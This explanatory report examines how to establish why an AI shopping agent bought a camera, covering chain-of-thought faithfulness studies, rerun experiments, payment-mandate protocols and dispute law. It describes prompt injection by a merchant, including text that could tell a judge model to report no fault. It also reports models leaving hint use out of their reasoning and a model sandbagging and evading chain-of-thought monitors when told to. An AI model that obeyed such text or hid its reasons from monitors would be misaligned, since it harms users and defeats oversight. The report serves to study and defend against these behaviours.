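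A log that looks complete can still omit information needed to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each state several times and ran a fixed sequence of actions from it, without a language model. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of the 24 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position of the random number generator that determined which calls would fail. Once the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original. The final results were the same throughout, so someone who checked only those would not have noticed the problem.

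### Mistaken judges

Even with a good trace, a judge model can be wrong about whether the run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-24B, a mid-sized open model, to judge 660 airline and retail runs, of which 64 had succeeded. It called 99% of them failures, and it was no more confident about the real failures than about the successes. In random pairs of one failed and one successful run, it gave the failed run the higher probability of failure only 43% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Success depended on the final contents of a database, and a successful conversation could end as politely as one where the agent had given up.

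This was one model with one prompt, and a stronger judge would probably do better. But purchases have the same difficulty, because the order confirmation for the camera looks the same in history A and history B. Human experts also disagree on some failures. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labelled the failures independently, their agreement on the decisive step was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some of a judge's apparent errors may therefore be cases where the experts could have settled on a different step.

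Text planted to manipulate a shopping assistant could also mislead a judge model, which has to read the text to find it in the trace of history B. A merchant who can tell shopping assistants to stop comparing could add a line telling any model that later reviews the purchase to report that nothing went wrong.

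## Testing an agent's stated reasons by rerunning it

Suppose the trace of history B includes the agent's stated reason, written when it stopped comparing: "This camera is $480, the lowest price so far and within the limit, so I'll buy it." This doesn't mention the planted text, but it could still be why the agent bought the camera, because an agent can read an instruction on a page and ignore it.

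A reviewer can treat the stated reason as a hypothesis. If the low price led to the purchase, the agent would probably have bought elsewhere had this merchant charged more, and it would have bought here even without the planted text. A reviewer who can rerun the agent can check both predictions.

Researchers often accept an agent's stated reasons without testing them. A language model's chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 of 27 did so.

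### Do models mention what influenced them?

The usual test is to plant a hint. Researchers ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and keep the cases in which the model switches to that answer. They then check whether its reasoning acknowledges the hint:

faithfulness rate = (influenced cases that acknowledge the hint) / (all influenced cases)

In 2025, a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen tried this with six kinds of hint. Richard Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that in the team's tests, when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

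Young then ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. He used 498 multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and the models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning had relied on the hint and acknowledged it. The faithfulness rate was 69.7% overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

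Young also classified the cases in a second way, by searching the reasoning for keywords and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
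| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Somebody got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on the definition, because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even when the stated reason for the answer is something else. In history B, a keyword search would count "the page tells me to stop comparing", although only a sentence like "I'm stopping because the page tells me to" gives the page as the reason.

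Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice what the Anthropic team had found. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the provider may have updated the model in the meantime. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so a fraud team can't use it as the probability that a shopping agent's stated reason is true.

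Young also ran each model only once per question with each hint, so some answers may have changed to the hinted option by chance. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. It also uses open-ended questions, because a model is less likely to guess the hinted answer when it has no short list of options.

The woman who asked for the camera might see only the assistant's final message, which can leave out even more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. In 55.4% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer didn't. Both mentioned it in 32.4%, and neither did in 11.8%. An answer can omit a hint simply for brevity, so these figures don't prove that the models were hiding anything. But an operator that stores only the final messages will lose much of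 the evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that researchers are too quick to call reasoning unfaithful when it doesn't mention a hint, because this assumes that a model's computation can be written out as a neat series of steps. The objection is reasonable, since reasoning can omit one influence and still be accurate about the others. The price may have contributed to the camera purchase, but the omitted influence matters most to the reviewer.

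### Reasoning text inside an agent pipeline

The hint experiments use single questions. Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts without Thinking*, studied a system at Intel Labs in which several language-model agents cooperate to help factory technicians. One agent plans, others look up instructions and write an answer, and another checks it for safety. The researchers asked the system questions about taking apart and assembling toy vehicles, as a stand-in for factory work, and questions that technicians had suggested.

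Researchers compared three small models with versions trained to reason at length, and rated both answers and reasoning from −1 (dangerous) to 1 (correct). The reasoning versions gave worse answers. Ratings of the reasoning correlated only weakly with ratings of the answers, and the reasoning was often incomplete whether the answer was right or wrong.

In one case, a user asked what the toy truck's "dump box" was connected to. The model's reasoning began with the toy but soon turned to clutches and solenoids, which are parts of real machinery, and its answer repeated the mistake. Manuvinakurike and colleagues could see where the reasoning had gone wrong but not why. The model might have relied on what it knew about real trucks, or long instruction documents might have made it miss the relevant details. They call such text "explanations without explainability".

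These results concern the quality of the reasoning, not its faithfulness. A model can faithfully write out bad reasoning and then give a bad answer because of it. The researchers could have chosen between the two explanations of the dump-box error by giving the model shorter instructions and asking again.

### When reasoning text is informative

The strongest evidence in favour of reasoning text comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for difficult work. A model can use a simple hint, such as a professor's opinion, without writing anything down, but a hint that takes several steps to decipher is more likely to show up in the reasoning text.

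METR wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One of the harder ones gave the answer as the length of a phrase plus 4,002. The model had failed each maths problem in all ten attempts, so when it got one right with a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs, the clues were too hard to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the reasoning plausibly left out both the main steps and any mention of the clue.

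METR also gave OpenAI's o3 model the problem and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the other model had used a clue. This detector correctly identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and 96.2% of those in which it hadn't. It was almost as accurate on the simplest clues, even though the reasoning often didn't mention them.

A detector probably wouldn't do as well on the camera purchase. "Stop comparing and buy here" is a simple instruction, so the agent doesn't need to work it out in writing. A correct answer to a hard maths problem also looks suspicious without working, whereas a low price is an ordinary reason to buy a camera. Even if the detector kept its accuracy, most of its alarms could be false. If planted text had influenced one purchase in 100, it would have influenced only about 21% of the purchases the detector flagged.

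Newer models may also reveal less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor through its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the monitors during sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

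OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. It also reports that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than Sol and is much more robust to prompt injection. A shopping agent built on Astra might therefore be less likely to follow the planted text, but if it did, its reasoning might also be less likely to show it.

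According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped Transformers, an architecture that can do more of its processing before it writes anything. Some safety researchers were more worried about other companies, which they feared would take the technique further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. A test based on what the agent does, rather than what it writes, would still work in that case.

### The rerun test, step by step

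To find out whether the planted text made a difference, the operator of the shopping assistant could do the following:

1. Restore the state the agent was in just after it opened the merchant's page. This requires the same model and settings, the woman's instruction, the agent's earlier messages, its tools, saved copies of the web pages and a dummy checkout.
2. Change one condition. Here, the operator replaces the planted text with a harmless passage of the same length, so that the page differs in nothing else.
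3. Run the agent many times with the original page and many times with the altered one. Repetition is necessary because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random.
4. Compare how often the agent buys from this merchant.

The operator can test the stated reason the same way, by keeping the planted text and raising the price from $480 to $499, above another shop's price of $495. All the results below are invented.

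| Version of the page | Runs in which the agent buys here |
|---|---|
| As the agent saw it | 18 of 20 |
| Planted text replaced | 3 of 20 |
| Planted text kept, price raised to $499 | 17 of 20 |

Replacing the text lowers the purchase rate from 90% to 15%. If the text had no effect, a gap at least this large would appear about three times in a million. Raising the price so that it is no longer the lowest so far hardly changes the rate. Both results contradict the agent's stated reason for buying, which was that the price was the lowest so far.

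The runs with the original page check whether the agent was restored correctly. If it had bought in only 2 of these 20 runs, the operator should suspect that the saved state was incomplete or that the original purchase was a fluke.

The operator could also change the reasoning text. Young describes earlier experiments by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it to see whether the answers changed. The answers depended on the reasoning more in some tasks than in others. In the camera case, the operator could delete the sentence about the price and let the agent continue from there. If the agent still bought the camera, that sentence wasn't necessary for the purchase.

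### From an average effect to one purchase

The difference of 75 points is an average over runs, but a dispute is about the one run in which the agent spent the woman's money. The question is whether the agent would have bought here in that run if the page had not contained the planted text.

Nobody can observe the same run both with and without the text. But each run must be one of four kinds, and the test results put bounds on how common each kind is.

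| Kind of run | Share if the text never discourages a purchase | Share if it discourages as many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Buys here with or without the text | 15% | 5% |
| Buys here only with the text | 75% | 85% |
| Doesn't buy here either way | 10% | 0% |
| Buys here only without the text | 0% | 10% |

If the text never discourages a purchase, the last kind of run doesn't exist. The 15% of runs that buy here without the text would then also buy with it. Since 90% buy with the text, the other 75% must need it. The woman's agent did buy here, so the chance that the text was necessary is

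0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 83%

An agent might sometimes recognise the text as manipulation and leave the shop, which would break this assumption. This could happen in at most 10% of runs, because the agent buys in the other 90% when the text is there. The chance that the text was necessary could then be as high as 0.85/0.90, or about 94%, and 83% is the lowest it could be for these purchase rates.

Even so, the 83% describes all the runs that buy from this state. In one in six of them, the agent would have bought here anyway, and we can't tell from the calculation whether the woman's purchase was one of those. Storing the original run's random numbers wouldn't settle this, because changing the page changes the probability of every word that follows, so the same numbers can select quite different words.

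An average over many customers would be even less informative. If planted text raised the purchase rate by 75 percentage points across all of an assistant's users, it might have caused nearly every purchase by people who left the choice of shop open, and none by those who had named this merchant. Explaining one purchase requires rerunning the agent from its state at the time of that purchase. It also requires the trace, because reruns can show that the text mattered without showing which steps led from the text to the payment.

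The operator also has to measure the right outcome. If this merchant did have the best offer, the agent might buy the same camera in 18 of 20 runs without the planted text, so the difference in purchases would be zero. Counting how many shops the agent opened before it paid would still reveal the text's effect.

### Noise, changed pages and retired models

Twenty runs of each version give only a rough estimate. With 18 purchases against 3, the 95% range is about 46 to 87 percentage points for the difference and about 52% to 94% for the chance that the text was necessary. The price test is also imprecise, since 18 purchases against 17 is compatible with a price effect of up to about 27 percentage points.

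A smaller effect takes many more runs to detect. If a change to the page raised the purchase rate from 10% to 15%, the operator would need almost 700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. A single run of each version is weak evidence, because an agent with a 50% chance of buying in either case would buy with the text and not without it in a quarter of such pairs. Testing many changes also makes false positives more likely. If the operator tests 20 sentences that have no effect, using the usual 5% significance level, the chance that at least one appears to matter is about 64%.

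Even saved copies of every page the agent opened may not be enough to rerun it. Without the planted text, the agent may visit the four shops it skipped in the original run, and the trace doesn't contain their pages. If the operator downloads them months later, the prices and stock may have changed. The operator can avoid this problem by stopping each run at the agent's next action and recording only whether it keeps comparing shops.

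The model may have changed too, or the provider may have retired it. A rerun on a newer model shows what that model would do. If the newer model is better at resisting prompt injection, as OpenAI says Astra is, it might ignore the planted text in every run, and the operator could wrongly conclude that the text had never mattered. A hosted model can also change while keeping its name, which is one of the reasons Young gives for getting a different result with DeepSeek-R1. An operator that expects disputes would do better to run the test soon after a suspicious purchase, while the original model is still available.

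### Randomised shopping experiments

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) used the same logic in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* to study what influences shopping agents in general. They had agents choose between products in a mock online shop, and randomly varied each product's position on the page, its price, rating and number of reviews, and whether it had labels such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because labels were assigned at random, a difference in sales can't be due to better products getting better labels.

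They fitted a statistical model to almost 4,000 choices by each AI model. In the statistical model, each change to a product multiplies the odds that the agent chooses it. For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimated effect of an "Overall Pick" label was 1.060, which multiplies the odds by *e*^1.060, or about 2.9. A product the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time has odds of 1:9. With the label, the odds rise to about 2.9:9, a probability of 24.3%.

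The table gives the new probability for a product that starts at 10%. The last row is calculated from the published price estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price higher by 10% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 8.3% |

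A product's position also affected the agents' choices. If Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner, it was about five times as likely to choose it in one of the middle places in the top row. For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product from the second row to the first offset roughly a doubling of its price. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the same move offset a price increase of only about 17%. Telling the agents to ignore position did not substantially reduce the effect, and similar effects appeared when the agents received a plain text list instead of a web page.

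The reviewer of the camera purchase should therefore consider ordinary influences as well as planted text. In history A, the agent might state that this merchant had the best offer when it chose the merchant largely because it appeared at the top of the search results. The reviewer could test this by moving the merchant down the list and rerunning the agent.

Allouah and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the rerun test. An agent chose among eight products in 200 trials, with the positions shuffled each time. A second AI model then rewrote one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features, and the researchers repeated the trials with the same 200 shuffles. On average, the new description raised the product's market share by 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

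The effect of rewriting the description averaged about five points but varied widely between products. The rewritten description made no significant difference in 75% of the combinations of product category and model, so the average probably overstates the effect for most products. In other combinations the effect was large, such as 21.8 points for a mousepad with GPT-4.1 and 23.6 points for a phone cover with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

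The same team has since tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview. In a poster, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues report that sponsored labels still reduced selection, platform endorsements increased it, and the effect of position still differed between models, but they give no effect sizes. The current abstract of *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* adds that agents have become better at simple tasks with one clearly best product, and that a model update can drastically change which products sell.

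The consumer-choice experiments in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also found systematic biases that depended on the model, according to the literature review in *When Agents Shop for You* (2026). This supports the general finding, though not the exact numbers. All the effects above come from a mock shop and 2025 models, and Allouah and colleagues did not have people do the same tasks for comparison.

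### Explaining a decision by simulating alternatives

Changing one condition at a time is slow when there are many possible causes. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces CEMA, a method that considers many causes together, and tests it on simulated self-driving cars, whose decisions depend on what other drivers do.

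In one example, a self-driving car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA goes back to a moment before the lane change and simulates many ways the traffic could have developed from there. For each simulation, it records whether the car changed lanes, what the other vehicles did, and how well the car met its goals, such as arriving quickly.

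To explain the purpose of the lane change, CEMA compares the simulations with and without it:

effect on a goal = average result with the lane change − average result without it

If the largest difference is in travel time, the car changed lanes to arrive sooner. To explain what prompted the lane change, CEMA fits a simple model that predicts it from the other vehicles' behaviour and picks out the best predictor, which here is the slow, braking vehicle in front.

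The same approach could rank the planted text, the price and the merchant's position in a single batch of shopping runs that varied all three. But it relies on correlation across simulations, so it can't separate two causes that always occur together. It also needs a realistic simulator. Researchers have good traffic simulators, but for a shopping agent, somebody would have to simulate the other shops' pages.

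CEMA identified causes that agreed with experts' explanations, even with many other vehicles on the road. Participants in a user study rated its explanations on average at least as highly as those written by people, and CEMA's explanations increased their trust in self-driving cars.

*ACTER* (2024) showed participants a simulated car's highway crashes, along with explanations of how different earlier actions could have changed the outcome. The explanations did not help non-experts diagnose and correct the failures. A woman disputing a $480 payment might likewise need someone to interpret the rerun results for her.

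### Evidence from inside the model

Reruns show whether a change in the input changes the action. Researchers with access to a model's internals can also examine how the model gets from input to action. For example, they can use an attribution graph, which traces how features inside the model influence one another and the output.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how Anthropic used these graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When researchers gave the model a problem with an expected solution, the graph showed that it had worked backwards from that solution instead of solving the problem. When they left out the expected solution, the model's chain of thought described using a calculator, but the graph showed that the model had guessed.

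In history B, an attribution graph might show whether features related to the planted text or to the price contributed more to the decision to stop comparing. Unlike a rerun, it would describe the computation behind the original output, if someone could reproduce that computation exactly. A whole purchase would still be difficult to explain this way, because each graph explains a small piece of output and the agent produced many such pieces between the instruction and the payment.

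People outside the company that runs the model can rarely do this kind of analysis, because it requires the model's parameters and the internal activity behind the output, which companies with closed models generally don't share. Even the operator of a shopping assistant may only rent access to someone else's model, sending it text and receiving text back. The issuer, the merchant and the cardholder usually have less access still. If the assistant runs on an open-weight model, an outside expert could inspect it, but would need the exact version of the model and the full text it received, including the merchant's page as it was at ten past two that night.

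## Authorisation records and legal duties to explain

Few people outside the company that runs a shopping agent can investigate why it acted, but many outsiders can check its mandate, the signed record of what its principal authorised. A mandate records permission but doesn't explain why the agent acted. The law also requires companies to explain certain things to customers, though most of these duties predate shopping agents.

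### The mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two kinds of mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the merchant checks it. A Payment Mandate covers the payment. The merchant's payment processor, the card network and the credential provider (the company that supplies the cardholder's payment details) all check it.

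Either kind can be open, which means it sets limits, or closed, which means it authorises one particular purchase. A principal who is present can look at the final basket and sign the closed mandates herself. If she is away, she signs open mandates beforehand and the agent signs the closed ones later. The camera purchase took place at 02:10, so we will suppose the woman had left the agent to make it without her.

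The protocol relies on digital signatures and hashes. A signer produces a signature with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed and whether the document has changed since. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it changes if the document does. Following the flow in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase would go like this:

1. The agent drafts the two open mandates and repeats back to the woman what it expects to buy.
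2. A "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software and not on a language model, shows her the drafts. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and it signs them with her key. Both mandates include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. That night, the agent fills a basket. The merchant signs a record of the checkout, including the camera and its price of $480.
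4. The agent signs a closed Checkout Mandate and a closed Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of the merchant's record, which ties them to this basket.
5. The credential provider checks the payment mandates and releases a payment token, a substitute for the card number.
6. The merchant checks the checkout mandates against the basket and requests the payment. Its processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout.
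7. The merchant and the processor each sign a receipt.

The woman's limit of "under $500" becomes a maximum of 49,999 cents in the open Payment Mandate. "A camera" is harder to express because AP2's standard limit on items is a list of acceptable product numbers. The agent would have to list particular cameras, leave the limit out, or use a new type of limit that the merchant also supports. A merchant that finds the request too vague can require the woman to come back and confirm.

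She could also have restricted the mandate to shops she knew. That would have stopped the purchase in history B, where planted text cut the agent's comparison short, but also the genuine bargain in history A.

### What the signatures prove

Someone with the full set of mandates and receipts can show that the woman's key approved these limits, that the agent's key approved this basket, and that the merchant offered this camera for $480. Altering any of these documents afterwards would break a signature or a hash. These records would settle some disputes, including the kind that *Agentic Commerce Bench* warned about, in which a principal falsely denies having delegated a purchase.

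The proof is weaker under what AP2 calls the Trusted Agent Provider model, in which the company behind the shopping assistant obtains the woman's consent on its own screen and signs with its own key. The signature then proves only that the company vouches for her consent, so it is not independent evidence if she is in a dispute with that company.

A manipulated agent might also try to get around the spending limit by using one open mandate for several purchases at once, which is not allowed. AP2 allows credential providers, networks and processors to reject overlapping mandates but doesn't require them to. Unless someone keeps track, an agent could spend up to $499.99 more than once.

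In history B, every check succeeds. The price is within the limit, the agent's signature is valid, and the basket matches the merchant's record. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible and treats every agent as a potential attacker. It offers two protections when planted text leads an agent to a bad choice: the merchant's signature guarantees that the offer is genuine, and the limits bound the loss. But in history B the merchant that signed the offer also planted the text, and the limits allow a loss of the full $480.

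The signed checkout record describes the order but not the product page the agent read. The mandates can therefore be identical in histories A and B, so a reviewer who verifies every signature may still be unable to tell which one occurred.

Security researchers tested this weakness in early 2026 on a working shopping agent built with an earlier version of AP2. Fairly simple planted text could change which products the agent favoured and lead it to disclose sensitive customer data. The test shows that an attacker can influence an agent's choice even when the agent uses a payment protocol with signed mandates. It used only one prototype, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would succeed against commercial assistants.

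More detailed limits would help only in part. Borthwick and Msebenzi (2026), in *Verifiable Intent*, point out that existing limits describe the transaction itself, such as the item, the amount and the buyer, and they propose another set of limits for the conditions around it. The woman might want a rule that the agent compares every shop it finds. AP2 allows new types of limit, but each needs a method for checking it. A merchant can't tell from a basket how many other shops the agent visited, so checking her rule would require an execution log.

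### Visa's and Mastercard's records

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol mainly helps merchants tell an approved shopping agent from a malicious bot. According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, the agent signs its requests to the merchant's server. The merchant rebuilds the signed text from parts of the request and checks the signature with the agent's public key. A valid signature shows that the request came unaltered from an agent Visa has approved.

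The protocol also carries information for recognising the consumer and making the payment, along with a field called "agent intent". Visa describes the field as an indication that a trusted agent wants to buy a specific product or retrieve details about it. In both histories, the agent intended to buy this camera, but the field would not contain its reason for choosing this shop.

A separate service, Visa Intelligent Commerce, handles the consumer's permission. According to Visa's developer documentation, the consumer approves a purchase instruction, normally with a passkey (a sign-in key tied to a device), and the agent's provider must register with Visa before it can obtain payment credentials. The service is also meant to keep the agent's payments consistent with the original instruction and to supply data for managing disputes.

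Mastercard's counterpart is Verifiable Intent, developed with Google and designed to work with AP2. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, writes that it links the cardholder's identity, the consumer's specific instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant in one tamper-resistant record. He expects this record to resolve disputes "quickly and fairly". The specification is a draft, version 0.1, according to *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, Ecosyste.ms' copy of the project's own description.

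The record has three layers, which Legal Context Protocol, an independent summary, describes as follows.

| Layer | Who signs | What it records | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The card issuer | Which consumer the payment card belongs to | About a year |
| Intent | The consumer | Limits, such as amounts, kinds of merchant and places | About 15 minutes for an immediate purchase, or 24 hours to 30 days for an agent acting alone |
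| Action | The agent, when it acts alone | The purchase it made under those limits | – |

The issuer's signature on the first layer ties the record to a cardholder whom a bank has identified, so the evidence doesn't depend only on the assistant's provider. But like AP2's mandates, the record shows whether the agent stayed within its scope, which it did in history B.

*Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, says both networks authenticate agents with a system called Web Bot Auth. A merchant or its security provider can therefore check a shopping agent's identity in much the same way on either network. An authenticated agent is still vulnerable to text on a page, because authentication identifies the sender of a request and doesn't examine what the sender has read.

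### What the law requires someone to explain

None of the four sets of rules below gives the woman a general right to learn why her agent chose this shop.

| Rules | What they concern | Do they apply to the camera payment? |
|---|---|---|
| US adverse-action notices | The reasons for a credit decision | Not if the issuer merely declines the payment as suspected fraud |
| EU data protection law, as interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* | The logic of an automated decision, which can include a score | Probably not if a person genuinely reviews the payment |
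| Article 86 of the EU AI Act | A decision based on certain high-risk AI systems | No, because fraud detection is outside the relevant category |
| US model-risk guidance for banks | How a bank manages its models | Probably to the scoring model, but reportedly not to agentic AI |

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, close an account or make its terms worse. The reasons must be specific and reflect the factors the lender actually considered. Telling applicants that their score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help applicants.

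Attributions suit this task fairly well, and the commentary accepts more than one baseline. A lender may look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of all applicants, or below the average of those who only just passed. The choice of baseline can change the list of reasons for the same refusal, as it can with SHAP.

However, a declined card payment is usually not an adverse action, because Regulation B excludes a refusal to authorise a transaction at the point of sale. The commentary includes, as an example, a refusal where the circumstances suggest fraud. If the issuer declined the camera payment because the payment scored 0.80, it would not have to send the woman a notice under this rule. If it then closed her credit card account, it generally would have to send one, and the notice would have to explain the issuer's decision, not the agent's conduct.

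The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

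The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her personal data into that result. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, which SHAP values alone don't show.

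A company may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. It must then give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

This right applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21), the Court ruled that producing a score can itself be such a decision if another company draws strongly on it. A fraud score could arguably qualify if an issuer automatically blocked someone's account because of it. A single delayed camera purchase is a weaker case, particularly when a reviewer decides independently. The shopping agent also processes personal data, but its choice between two shops would rarely have a significant enough effect.

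Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to clear explanations of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide them if the decision significantly affects the person in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only to high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and not to all of those. Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness but expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud, and it doesn't list shopping assistants.

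It is now less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The Act originally applied it from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its own date arguably did not move. But Article 86 depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system, and people may have little practical use of it before December 2027.

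US bank regulators also expect banks to test their models, document how they work and understand their limits. Their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A fraud score fits that definition well. The regulators' 2026 guidance is reported to exclude generative and agentic AI. If so, it contains nothing specific about explaining a shopping agent's run, even if the bank operated the agent. Either way, such guidance is for banks and their supervisors, and doesn't entitle a customer to an explanation.

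### Who has to prove what in a dispute

Suppose the woman sees the $480 on her statement and disputes it. What anyone has to prove depends on what she claims.

| Her claim | Who would probably have to prove what | The most useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| She never authorised the agent | The issuer would have to show that she did | The open mandate and how she approved it |
| The agent exceeded her limits | The issuer would have to show authority for this payment | The open and closed mandates |
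| The merchant manipulated the agent | She would have to show the manipulation and her loss | The saved page, the execution log and reruns |

If she paid by credit card in the United States, the Truth in Lending Act requires the issuer to prove that the use was authorised. If it wasn't, she generally owes at most $50. Use is unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. A person has apparent authority if the cardholder's own conduct led others to reasonably believe that the person had permission. In history B, the woman asked for a camera and received one, so a claim of unauthorised use would probably fail.

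Debit cards come under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. The bank again has the burden of proof, but a customer who gives another person the means to pay is generally responsible for that person's payments until the customer tells the bank to stop honouring them. This includes payments that exceed the permission given. A software agent isn't a person in this sense, though the company that operates it might be. It is unclear whether giving the agent a payment token counts as giving the company the means to pay.

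In the EU, the second Payment Services Directive requires the payment provider to prove that it authenticated a disputed payment and recorded it accurately, and that no technical fault affected it. A record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer consented. Mandates add evidence of consent, but a court might still have to decide whether a customer who agreed to limits in advance consented to a payment whose merchant and exact price they never saw. The directive also allows refunds of some payments if the customer didn't agree to an exact amount and was charged more than they could reasonably have expected. The woman set a limit of $500, so she would have little basis for claiming a refund of $480 on that ground.

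Card networks have their own chargeback procedure, in which the issuer takes the money back from the merchant, who can contest this with evidence. Mastercard says that its transaction data gives retailers an audit trail for such disputes. AP2 sets out how to verify a set of mandates as evidence, but leaves others to decide how to resolve disputes, how long the mandates must be kept and how to retrieve them. If nobody kept the Checkout Mandate, the issuer might be able to prove that the woman authorised a payment to this merchant, but not what she agreed to buy.

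A claim of manipulation is harder for her. In ordinary civil cases, the person who makes a claim usually has to prove it, so she would need to show that the merchant planted the text, that it affected the purchase and that she lost something as a result. If this merchant had the best offer anyway, she might have lost no money. But a merchant that planted the text would have difficulty relying on the agent's apparent authority, because it could not reasonably believe that the agent was acting freely for her.

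Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract is not invalid merely because software (an "electronic agent") took part in making it, provided that the software's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind. The Act doesn't specify when manipulation by a third party makes the action no longer attributable to that person. The law also hasn't settled how much of a loss the agent's operator should bear from an attack that AP2's designers consider impossible to prevent, or whether the operator could avoid that loss through its terms of service.

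The operator is the party most likely to hold the evidence the woman needs. None of the four sets of rules requires it to save the merchant's page or rerun the agent for her, and AP2 doesn't require it to keep an execution log. A court could order the operator to hand over whatever it had kept, but suing for that order could easily cost more than the camera.
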